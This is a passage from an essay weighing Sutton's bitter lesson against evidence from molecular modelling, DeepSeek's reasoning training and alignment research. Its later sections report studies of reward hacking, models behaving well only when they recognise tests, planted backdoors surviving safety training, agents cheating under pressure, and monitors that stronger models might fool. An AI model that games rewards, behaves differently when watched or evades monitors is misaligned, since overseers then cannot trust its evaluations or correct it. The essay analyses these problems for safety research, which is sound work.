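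This suggests a rule that Sutton's essay lacks. An exact symmetry rules out only wrong answers, so in principle it can't raise the lowest loss a model can reach, however much data and compute are available. An approximation such as locality also rules out some right answers, and with enough data its errors limit how accurate the model can become. In practice, building in an exact symmetry can also introduce an approximation. Equivariant networks cut off their tensors at some maximum order, which Qu and colleagues argue makes very sharp angular patterns hard to represent.

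The remaining question about exact symmetries is whether building them in is worth the extra computation. Ignoring the order of atoms and the position of the whole molecule takes almost none, so even models designed to have as few built-in assumptions as possible keep these two. Deriving forces from an energy takes more computation, but simulations often need it. The case for building in rotation is less clear, because networks can learn it well and building it in can make them slow. Creed and colleagues still list the value of built-in physics at extreme scale as an open question.

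Even supporters of equivariance give up some built-in symmetry for speed. Kavanagh's group kept rotational symmetry but dropped the built-in guarantee for mirror images because this made their models 1.5 to 2 times as fast and changed accuracy by less than 3%.

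## Does the scaling test predict winners or only explain them afterwards?

The evidence on built-in symmetry counts for or against Sutton's advice depending on the baseline and on how researchers measure compute. This matters more once the winning method is known, because people can then choose the baseline and compute measure that make the scaling test look right. To find out whether the test predicts winners, we would need to know how many methods passed it and then faded, and nobody has kept that record.

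### Survivors and elastic labels

All four cases in Sutton's essay are successes. This invites survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a rule only by the examples that lasted. Failures are hard to find because few people write histories of methods that nobody uses.

Whether a method counts as general also depends on what it is compared with. Convolutional networks look general next to the hand-designed image features they replaced, but hand-built next to vision transformers. Their victory in 2012 counts as a win for general methods, but if vision transformers had beaten them for good, that would have counted as one too.

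An invented example shows how much the missing failures matter. Suppose 100 methods boom and 10 of them last. The scaling test is fairly good, passing 9 of the 10 that last and 30 of the 90 that don't.

| | Endure | Fade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 9 | 30 | 39 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 60 | 61 |

Someone choosing a method during its boom has to pick from the 39 that pass the test, and only 9 of those, or 23%, will endure. That is better than the 10% they would get by choosing at random. The test looks much stronger to a historian who studies only the winners, because nine out of ten of them passed.

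The test is much better at ruling methods out than at picking winners, since only 1 of the 61 methods that fail it endures. Its main weakness is false positives. Of the 39 methods that pass, 30 do not last, so only 23% of passing methods endure. Passing the one enduring method it missed would raise that share only to 25%, while cutting the false positives from 30 to 9 would raise it to 50%.

If the labels are vague, people can hide these errors by changing how they classify methods afterwards. They might decide that the 30 failures were hand-built after all, and that the one missed winner was more general than it looked. The test would then have a perfect record, even though it hadn't helped anyone choose a method.

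### Twenty years of computer-vision papers

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) studied a much larger sample than Sutton's four cases. They drew about 200 papers at random from each year of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read the titles and abstracts and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales: learning over engineering, search over hand-written rules of thumb, scalability with compute, generality, and a preference for mathematical principles over imitating the brain. For each year, Yousefi and Collins checked whether papers with higher total scores had more citations by July 2024.

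In each year before 2015, the total score out of 50 explained at most 5% of the variation in the logarithm of citations. It explained 17% for papers from 2015, when each extra point went with about 15% more citations. The share was about 13% for 2016 and 2017, fell to 0.2% for 2021 and was 9% for 2024. Higher scores for scalability usually went with more citations. But from 2016 to 2021, papers that scored higher for search had fewer citations than papers with the same scores on the other scales. Yousefi and Collins warn that the scales overlap heavily, so results for any single scale are unreliable.

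Citations reflect a method's popularity as well as its merit, because researchers working on a popular method cite earlier papers about it whether or not the method lasts. The link between citations and the essay was strongest from 2015 to 2017, when deep learning was spreading through computer vision.

The scores have a similar problem. The instructions listed deep learning as an example of both learning and generality, so a deep-learning paper would score well almost by definition. The models that assigned the scores dated from 2024 and had presumably learned from text describing which methods had won. They agreed with each other fairly well on four of the five scales, but no human experts checked their scores.

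The appendix shows how loosely the label "search" can be applied. One model gave the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need* 8 out of 10 for search because attention "can be considered a form of search". The instructions listed gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's parameters, as a search algorithm, so almost any neural network could qualify. A better study would hide the methods' names from the scorers and check which methods the strongest systems still used ten years later.

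### Brooks, Nielsen and Szepesvári

Brooks thinks researchers still need as much human ingenuity as before but now apply it to other parts of the work. People designed convolution so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture, and they still choose the architecture, plan the training and label the data. His example is a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed-limit sign, apparently because it hadn't learned that stop signs are red. He argues that collecting enough labelled pictures to teach it this would build in knowledge just as much as programming it directly. He also objects to the amount of money and electricity used, and concludes that a fair comparison has to include everything a solution requires.

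One reply is that people can reuse much of this effort. Programming a system to allow for changes in lighting solves one problem in vision, while the Transformer's design is now used for text, pictures and proteins. The human effort per task can therefore fall even if each training run costs more. Brooks's worry about hardware has also not been borne out. He cited computer architects who thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was moving from one year to twenty, but at the recent rate reported by Epoch AI, performance per dollar doubles in under two years. He is still right about total cost. A scaling curve that leaves out years of tuning makes the method that received more of it look better than it is, as happened when researchers compared vision transformers with outdated convolutional networks.

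The physicist Michael Nielsen, a self-described outsider, is more concerned with timing. He notes that Deep Blue scored positions using about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One feature, which gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own pawn if that pawn could capture, was critical in the second game against Kasparov in 1997. Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have easily beaten an AlphaZero-style system built at the time. So even if general methods "ultimately" win, a researcher can't decide from that alone what to do for the next five or ten years.

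We could answer this objection if we specified the amount of compute in the forecast, which could then favour Deep Blue's approach on 1997 hardware and AlphaZero's on 2017 hardware. Nielsen's other objection is harder to answer. Nobody builds pocket calculators by training neural networks, and if we reply that calculators aren't AI, we come close to defining AI as whatever hand-written programs do badly. I think we can draw the line in advance by asking whether people can write down an exact procedure for the task and prove that it works, as they can for multiplication but not for recognising a cat. Nielsen quotes a similar suggestion from Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who thinks the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. In the experiments on molecules, exact constraints have held up better than approximate ones, which fits this suggestion.

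Csaba Szepesvári, a reinforcement-learning researcher, takes the most sceptical view. According to *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022), he considers it a fallacy that more data and less structure always win, because the history of AI is too short to show it. He thinks the actual bitter lesson is that nobody can predict what will work, and he recommends diversifying because researchers can't try everything.

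A funder who follows Szepesvári's sensible advice to diversify still has to choose which methods to include, and even a weak test is useful for that. In the invented example, if the methods' fates are independent, five picked at random have a 41% chance of including at least one that endures, while five picked from those that pass the scaling test have a 73% chance.

### What DeepSeek tried and abandoned

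Most companies publish only what worked, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek also described two failures. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason. An early version, R1-Zero, received rewards only for putting its answer in the required format and getting the final answer right. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training program compared them with one another:

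$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and *A*ᵢ sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so *A*ᵢ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Every token in an answer gets the same *A*ᵢ, regardless of how the model reached its conclusion. With this method, accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

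Giving every token the same credit looks wasteful, because one slip in a solution penalizes the nine good steps just as much. A process reward model, a second network that scores each step, is meant to fix this. DeepSeek tried one and found three problems. Individual steps are hard to define in general reasoning. They are also hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps by hand. And the model in training learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. DeepSeek found that the scorer was good at choosing among finished answers, but that it helped too little in large-scale training to justify the extra compute.

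DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The model broke its answers into parts, and a value network estimated which partial answers were worth continuing. DeepSeek then trained both the model and the value network on the search results and repeated the process. But text branches much faster than a board game. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion continuations that are only two tokens long. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each partial answer, and the search sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value network was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors held back the whole process.

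The failure of step-level rewards fits Sutton's argument, because a simple check on the answer worked better than a more elaborate scheme based on people's ideas about good reasoning. But search is one of the two families of methods he recommends, so the failure of tree search doesn't fit his argument. A defender could reply that R1 searches within its own text when it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. That description is reasonable, but it uses "search" loosely, and the same defender would surely have counted a successful tree search as support too.

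DeepSeek gave no figures for either failure, so we can't tell whether the methods had little room to improve or just needed more work. The company also warned that its failures didn't prove that either method couldn't produce good reasoning.

### Both methods by late 2026

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supplied some of the missing figures for step-level rewards. The researchers trained small language models on mathematics problems, using DeepSeek's method of comparing answers as the baseline. To assign step-level rewards, the training program sampled several continuations from each of five points in a solution and counted how many reached the right answer. A segment earned credit if it raised this success rate.

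The alternative did better than the baseline for the same number of training updates. But continuations used 91% of the tokens it generated, so within the same token budget it made 50 updates while the baseline made 584.

| What the comparison holds equal | Step-level reward's accuracy relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Training updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
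| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

Sampling one continuation per point instead of four cut the deficit at equal training time to 2.2 points. This is good evidence for DeepSeek's complaint about overhead and Brooks's insistence on total cost, but it doesn't show how the deficit changes with model size. At equal tokens, the deficit was 8.0, 9.1 and 10.0 points for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. That gives no sign that it shrinks with size, though Singh and colleagues ran only three repeats at each size.

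Step-level rewards survive mainly as a supplement to outcome checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes them as a way to add partial credit where those checks are sparse. Outcome checks alone remain attractive when a program can judge every answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for not training a separate reward model, whose errors might have outweighed the useful signal.

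Ten months after R1, DeepSeek went back to judging the reasoning, because a right answer can come from bad reasoning and a proof usually has no final number to check. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. Another model checked that the faults were real, because the verifier could otherwise earn full reward by giving the right score and inventing faults to justify it. Mathematicians supplied the scores for training at first, but an automated process supplied them in the last two rounds.

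DeepSeek also returned to search, this time over complete proofs. The system wrote 64 proofs for each hard problem, checked each one 64 times with the verifier, rewrote the best and repeated this for up to 16 rounds. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university contest in which the best human score was 90. These results show that a learned judge of reasoning can be worth training and running when a program can't check the answer. They don't reverse the 2025 conclusion about process reward models, because this verifier scores whole proofs instead of separate steps.

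Tree search has done best where a computer can check every step, as in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that DeepMind's AlphaProof, which used an AlphaZero-style value network, was part of the system that reached silver-medal level at the 2024 Olympiad. A year later the company Harmonic reached gold-medal level, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). *Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's system, which uses Monte Carlo tree search with a learned value function, much like the approach DeepSeek had abandoned. But even here, other methods compete strongly with tree search. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reported in February that the leading systems on PutnamBench, a set of contest problems for formal proof, wrote whole proofs and revised them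 using Lean's error messages.

Extra compute improves search less reliably outside formal proof, because the improvement depends on how good the check is. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that search often helps substantially in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist, but usually adds little to open-ended writing. If the check is poor, extra search can even lower accuracy, because it finds wrong answers that the check scores highly.

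### A scorecard

The table gives the verdict someone could reasonably have reached by applying the scaling test at the time. A hit means the verdict matched later events.

| Case | Verdict at the time | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers against LSTMs, 2017 | Back Transformers | They became standard | Hit, though they were already ahead |
| Pretraining, 2020 | Back it | It remains standard for language | Hit so far |
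| Diffusion against GANs for images, 2021 | Back diffusion | It became standard, though stable GANs also scale | Hit |
| Capsule networks, 2019 | Drop them | They stayed small | Hit |
| Convolution against vision transformers, 2020 | Drop convolution | Updated convolutional networks caught up | Miss |
| Linear attention, 2022 | Drop it | It endured in hybrids | Miss |
| Diffusion for text | Slightly better exponent, much worse start | Autoregression still leads | Undecided |
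| Built-in rotational symmetry | Depends on the baseline | Both approaches remain in use | Undecided |
| Step-level rewards, 2025 | No published curve | They survive as a supplement | Undecided |
| Tree search for language models, 2025 | No published curve | It works well with reliable checks | Undecided |

Four hits and two misses are weak evidence. Someone tossing a coin would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time, and anyone applying the test today already knows the outcomes. The famous cases also include few methods that faded, so we can't use them to estimate how often such methods pass the test, which was the number that mattered most in the invented example.

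Both misses came from judging a whole family of methods by one version, Performer in one case and convolutional networks with old training recipes in the other. A negative verdict is safer if researchers have tried several versions and tuned each one well.

### Simplicity, stability and hardware

Three other predictors are easier to use than a scaling curve. The first is simplicity. *Bitter lesson*, an encyclopedia article, quotes a Google paper on Switch Transformers for the claim that simple architectures with enough compute, data and parameters surpass more complicated algorithms. A researcher following this rule would have favoured Transformers, diffusion and outcome rewards and rejected capsule networks, but would also have rejected hybrid attention, which some of the largest open-weight models now use. "Simple" is also almost as open to interpretation as "general", since some people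 would call a Switch Transformer complicated because it is a mixture of experts.

Training stability also favours diffusion and counts against capsule networks, whose units became inactive as the networks got deeper. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) warns that step-level rewards can also make training less stable and produce needlessly long reasoning. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% when the step-level reward had a large weight, even though the reward still pointed in the right direction. But researchers can sometimes fix instability, as they did with GANs, so stability is a better predictor of which methods will spread soon than of which could eventually work.

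Hardware fit favours the Transformer over the LSTM and counts against capsule networks. It is a less helpful guide to image generation, since a GAN makes a picture in one pass and diffusion needs many. Hardware fit can also change quickly when engineers write better software, as they did for equivariant networks.

Of the three, I would give stable training the most weight, because researchers can't measure a scaling curve for a method that breaks whenever they enlarge it. All three work better as early checks than as replacements for the scaling test, and combining them with it could remove some of its false alarms. In the invented example, suppose 90% of the lasting methods and a third of the others pass a second, independent check. About 8 of the 9 winners and 10 of the 30 losers that passed the scaling test would pass this check too, so a method that passed both would have about a 45%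 chance of lasting instead of 23%. The real gain would be smaller because the checks aren't fully independent of the scaling test. A method that trains stably is also more likely to scale smoothly.

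## What would it mean for an alignment method to scale?

Researchers could apply the scaling test to Transformers or diffusion because they had a metric to plot against compute, such as loss or FID. For an alignment method, they first have to choose what to plot, and that depends on which of at least three meanings of "scale" they have in mind.

### Three meanings of "scale"

An alignment method could scale by improving when developers give it more compute, or by continuing to work as the model it controls becomes more capable. Alternatively, the alignment problem may shrink as models grow, so that developers need no special method.

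An invented example shows how a method can improve with compute and still fail to keep up with capability. Suppose a developer uses a small, trusted model to judge whether a larger model's answers are honest. The developer runs the judge many times on each answer and takes the majority verdict. At first each run is right 60% of the time. Then the larger model gets better at sounding honest, and each run is right only 40% of the time. If the runs are independent, the majority is right this often:

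| Runs per answer | Each run right 60% of the time | Each run right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With extra compute, the judge becomes nearly perfect on the old model but nearly always wrong on the new one. Neither column measures whether the larger model would have become more honest without a judge.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that RLHF worked pretty well on the models of the time but probably won't scale to superhuman models, because people can't reliably supervise them.

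Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a way to measure whether a method keeps up. The "alignment burden" is the amount of some resource, such as training data or compute, that a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. For each risk *r*, the proposed law is

$$B_r(N) = a_r N^{\alpha_r}$$

where *N* stands for capability, for example the number of parameters. If the safety budget grows in proportion to *N*, the method keeps up as long as the exponent is at most 1. With an exponent of 0.5, a model ten times larger needs 3.2 times the effort, and the share of the budget that this risk uses falls by about two thirds. With an exponent of 1.15 it needs 14 times the effort, and the share rises by 41%.

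The threshold exponent depends on how fast the compute budget for safety grows. Under Hoffmann's recipe, training compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so a developer who always spends a fixed share of it on safety could use a method whose compute needs grow as any power of the parameter count up to 2.

Total burden is harder to forecast than the burden of a single risk, because the fastest-growing risk eventually dominates. Suppose one risk imposes a burden of 90·*N*^0.5 and another 10·*N*^1.2, with *N* measured in multiples of the smallest model. The total first grows with an exponent of 0.57, which looks easy to manage, but at a thousand times the size the exponent is 1.15. Canale proves that for any sum of this kind, a power law fitted to small models underestimates the burden of larger ones.

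Canale also ran a pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with model size (exponent −0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as *N*^0.48. For sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, the estimated exponent was 0.89, but the uncertainty was too large to tell whether the true value is above or below 1. The pilot used questions with two possible answers and one low-compute form of training per risk, so it is weak evidence about frontier assistants. The exponents for false answers and dispositions also rose toward 1 among the larger models, so the low averages may not hold for models much larger than those tested.

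### Why the curve is hard to draw

These measurements require a safety target that someone can check. An answer can be checked against a ground truth, but nobody has a ground truth for a model's intentions. A reliably honest model and one that is honest only when it expects someone to check can give identical answers on a test.

Canale separates the alignment that a developer's own tests show from what an extra audit shows and from the true value. Suppose a developer has found and corrected *C* failures while *U* remain hidden, and an audit can find a share *p* of the hidden ones. The audited and true figures are then

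$$A_{\text{audit}} = \frac{C}{C + pU}, \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{C}{C+U}$$

Suppose 90 failures are corrected and 10 are hidden. The developer's tests show a correction rate of 100%, an audit that finds half of the hidden failures shows about 95%, and the true rate is 90%. If larger models hide their failures better, the share that the audit finds, *p*, falls, and the audited curve can stay flat or rise while true alignment gets worse.

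Researchers can create a ground truth by planting a fault. Canale planted a backdoor, a bad behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the behaviour within 128 to 256 examples, but safety training without it left the backdoor in place at four of the five model sizes. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can only do the second kind of training, and ordinary tests wouldn't show that it had failed. Planted faults are also an imperfect substitute for natural ones, because they may be easier to find.

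Most developers use proxy metrics instead, and some of these are easy to game. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. Its headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). With 52.7% of records unsafe, it scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

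The choice of metric can also decide whether safety appears to improve with capability. On the same R-Judge answers, F1 correlated with general knowledge at 0.76, but the share of safe records that a model correctly accepted correlated at only 0.16. Results also differed between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, yet it accepted only 4% of R-Judge's safe records. The AgentHarm score doesn't distinguish refusing a task from failing at it, so a model can look safe because it can't do the task.

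### When models notice the test

A further problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. If a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 5%. If a later model misbehaves just as often in real situations but recognises 90% of the tests, its measured rate is 1%, and the curve shows a false fivefold improvement.

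This already affects published results. Anthropic withheld full results from a set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that they were tests, and the company expected that the model recognised many more without saying so (Anthropic's release document, quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model for much the same reason. OpenAI found that one of its models began to mention alignment tests more often during training meant only to improve its capabilities.

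It isn't clear that evaluation awareness grows steadily with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that it follows a power law with size across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no such law within families. The second paper measured how well a simple classifier could tell tests from ordinary use by reading a model's internal activity, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion in the Gemma 2 family, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell and then partly recovered as size increased.

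Awareness of being tested may also affect a model's behaviour less than it seems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But a developer can't assume this for a new model, and checking it means comparing the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in situations it believes are real.

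### How much of safety is capability?

Ordinary safety benchmarks can still help show whether problems shrink by themselves. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how closely scores on such benchmarks followed general capability. They worried that a company could train a larger model and present its higher score on a "safety" benchmark as safety research.

They first collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most from model to model. This combination explained 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models. They used each model's total on this combination as its capabilities score.

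They then computed the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, and did the same with estimates of training compute. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models. It is 100% if the more capable model is always the safer one and −100% if it never is. The table covers chat models, and a higher score on any benchmark in it means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
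|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its safety training | −31.4% | −15.2% |
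| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's view | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, so by this measure they hardly differed from ordinary capability tests.

As with R-Judge, the result could depend on the formula. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy among chat models, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together:

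$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(q_c - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[q_c(1-q_c)\right]$$

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *q*_c is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower values are better. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, so the first term is zero for both. But the second term is 0.24 for the 60% model and 0.05 for the 95% model, which makes the more accurate model seem much better calibrated.

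### What a correlation leaves out

Khoja, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the findings in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called nostalgebraist pointed out that a correlation can be high even when the scores barely differ. If five models score 50.1, 50.2, 50.3, 50.4 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but the last model is hardly safer than the first. The paper mentioned that the slope also matters, but never defined the term. Nostalgebraist suggested reporting the variation in scores, or using only the slope.

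Adam Khoja replied that they had focused on correlations to have a standard measure across benchmarks, but he largely agreed that variation was the more natural way to frame the point. If scores barely change with capability, targeted safety work will usually improve them more than scaling does, so nobody can pass off scaling as safety work. He added that this isn't always true, and that scores may vary little for reasons unrelated to a benchmark's quality. His agreement about variation matters for the scaling test because Spearman's measure can show whether safety rises or falls with scale, but not how fast.

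Another commenter, shash42, objected that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety training, in which case the correlation would partly measure developers' safety efforts. Khoja accepted that the correlations aren't causal and may not hold for other models. However, the correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7% among base models, which have had only pretraining. This is some evidence that safety training isn't the whole explanation.

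A trend can also change or even reverse as models grow. Khoja and colleagues note that truthfulness seemed less tied to scale in weaker models, and they expected sycophancy to change in the same way. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) describes a reversal, in which better reasoning went with worse truthfulness below a certain model size and with better truthfulness above it. That size depended on the architecture and the training recipe. Someone who applied the scaling test only to the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction for larger ones, much as people misjudged linear attention from early comparisons.

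The effect of scale also varies between models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that larger Gemma models resisted attacks better, while larger Llama and Qwen models did worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put agents under pressure to meet performance targets. In some pairs from the same family, the larger model cheated where the smaller one hadn't, and in others the reverse happened. So anyone who claims that alignment improves with scale needs to specify which property and which kind of model they mean.

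### Which problems, and which solutions?

Khoja and colleagues draw a bitter lesson for safety research from the correlations. They argue that safety researchers can leave the problems that scale will solve to the people building more capable models, and should work on those that will remain, such as resistance to jailbreaks. They also give a practical reason: if AI systems start to do most AI research, there may be little compute for safety, and it would be a mistake to spend it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

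This advice is sensible if the benchmarks measure the right properties, but some of them don't. Ren and colleagues classed QuALITY as a benchmark for scalable oversight (people supervising systems more capable than themselves) because researchers use it in oversight experiments. But a model's own score on QuALITY measures how well the model reads, not whether a weaker judge could catch its mistakes. The high correlation is therefore a good reason not to treat that score as evidence of safety, but it gives little reason to expect scale to solve oversight.

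Some researchers argue, as a corollary to Sutton's bitter lesson, that alignment research should look for methods that turn extra compute into extra safety. They call this the sweet lesson. One candidate is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a longer debate should make the judge more confident of the truth. Another is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, which would qualify if its tools can find the most important features first and fill in the rest as compute allows.

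Such a method also has to approach something safe as compute increases. In the invented example, the judge that is right 40% of the time converges on the wrong answer. Likewise, in reward hacking, the learned reward can keep rising while the behaviour people want gets worse. On this view, researchers should use theory to work out what a method would do with unlimited compute, and experiments to check whether the assumptions hold in practice.

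The two lessons are compatible because one is about choosing problems and the other is about choosing solutions. Ren and colleagues recommend judging a new safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. If it does, researchers can move on to other problems.

More specifically, Stephen McAleer proposes that alignment training should use compute on the scale of capability training. Brown (2025) presented McAleer's case in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* and noted his own disagreements with it. McAleer worries that when developers train agents with large amounts of reinforcement learning, a little alignment training at the end may not be enough, because a capable model might recognise the alignment tasks and behave well only on them. He also expects such agents to outsmart smaller models that monitor them.

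McAleer's main remedy is a contest between two networks, somewhat like a GAN. A generator *G* looks for behaviour that will fool a discriminator *D*, which has to decide whether an agent has cheated:

$$\min_D \max_G \Pr\left[D(x) \neq y(x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a record of what an agent did and *y*(*x*) is the truth about whether it cheated. With enough compute, the discriminator should become hard to fool. Developers could then use it to train agents throughout reinforcement learning and to monitor them afterwards.

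Brown agrees that a little training at the end won't be enough. But he thinks high-compute agents make familiar problems such as reward hacking worse and don't create a fundamentally new one. He also thinks a weaker model may be able to monitor a stronger one, because monitoring is easier than acting. In the invented example, he thinks the judge may stay above 50% for longer than McAleer expects. Nobody can settle this by argument, because it depends on how quickly each task gets harder.

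The formula also shows the proposal's weak point, which Brown raises himself. The contest needs *y*(*x*), which a computer can supply when the question is whether the agent tampered with a program's tests, but not when it is whether the agent gave misleading advice. The discriminator could become very robust where the truth is known, and developers would have to hope that this robustness carried over to cases where it isn't. McAleer therefore also wants research on oversight methods that don't need a ground truth.

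### Better aligned and still riskier

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to match the higher stakes. He points to remaining problems with dishonesty, reward hacking and adversarial attacks. He thinks researchers need ways to turn compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to what people intend. He doesn't think they are missing one clever idea, or that they can wait for AI to solve alignment for them.

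Risk can grow even as alignment improves. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000, and its successor does so half as often. If people give the successor ten times as many tasks, it will take five times as many harmful actions. Each may also do more damage, because people trust more capable models with more important work.

Anthropic's reports fit this picture fairly well. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as more capable, used more autonomously and better at working around restrictions than earlier models. The improvement hasn't been steady, since the later Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in Anthropic's behavioural tests, and Opus 5 then did better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit. In September 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very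 low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

These ratings are judgements, and no formula connects them to the test scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from Anthropic's newest model is still low, but describes the company's method as collecting a lot of data and then going by feel. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limits of its assessment, including undetected evaluation awareness and the possibility that dangerous tendencies will change suddenly with scale.

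Barak drew his graphs from intuition, as he acknowledges in the title. He is somewhat reassured that models don't yet show much scheming or collusion, which lets developers use models to monitor other models. If that changed, he writes, alignment would be hard to measure, let alone improve.

Khoja advises leaving a problem to capability researchers if it shrinks reliably as models improve, but Barak would keep working on it if it shrinks more slowly than the stakes rise. Even a high correlation doesn't settle this, because it doesn't measure how fast the problem shrinks. If the rate of harmful actions halves, their total stays the same when use of the model doubles, but grows fivefold when use grows tenfold.

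## Which alignment methods improve with more compute?

Few alignment methods have published curves of results against compute. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the most careful ones, and they show that extra compute can help or harm depending on what a developer uses it for. The evidence for newer methods is thinner, and the curves often plot results against something other than compute.

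### How human feedback becomes a reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so RLHF learns one from people's choices. People read pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores predict the choices:

$$\Pr(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score and raises B's.

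Next the developer uses the reward model to improve the language model, called the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters so that its answers score higher. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy generates *n* answers with its parameters unchanged, and a program keeps the answer with the highest score.

The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a hard search for high-scoring answers finds some that it overrates. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons it was trained on, it may keep giving higher scores for length after the extra words have stopped helping.

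### Pushing a reward model too far

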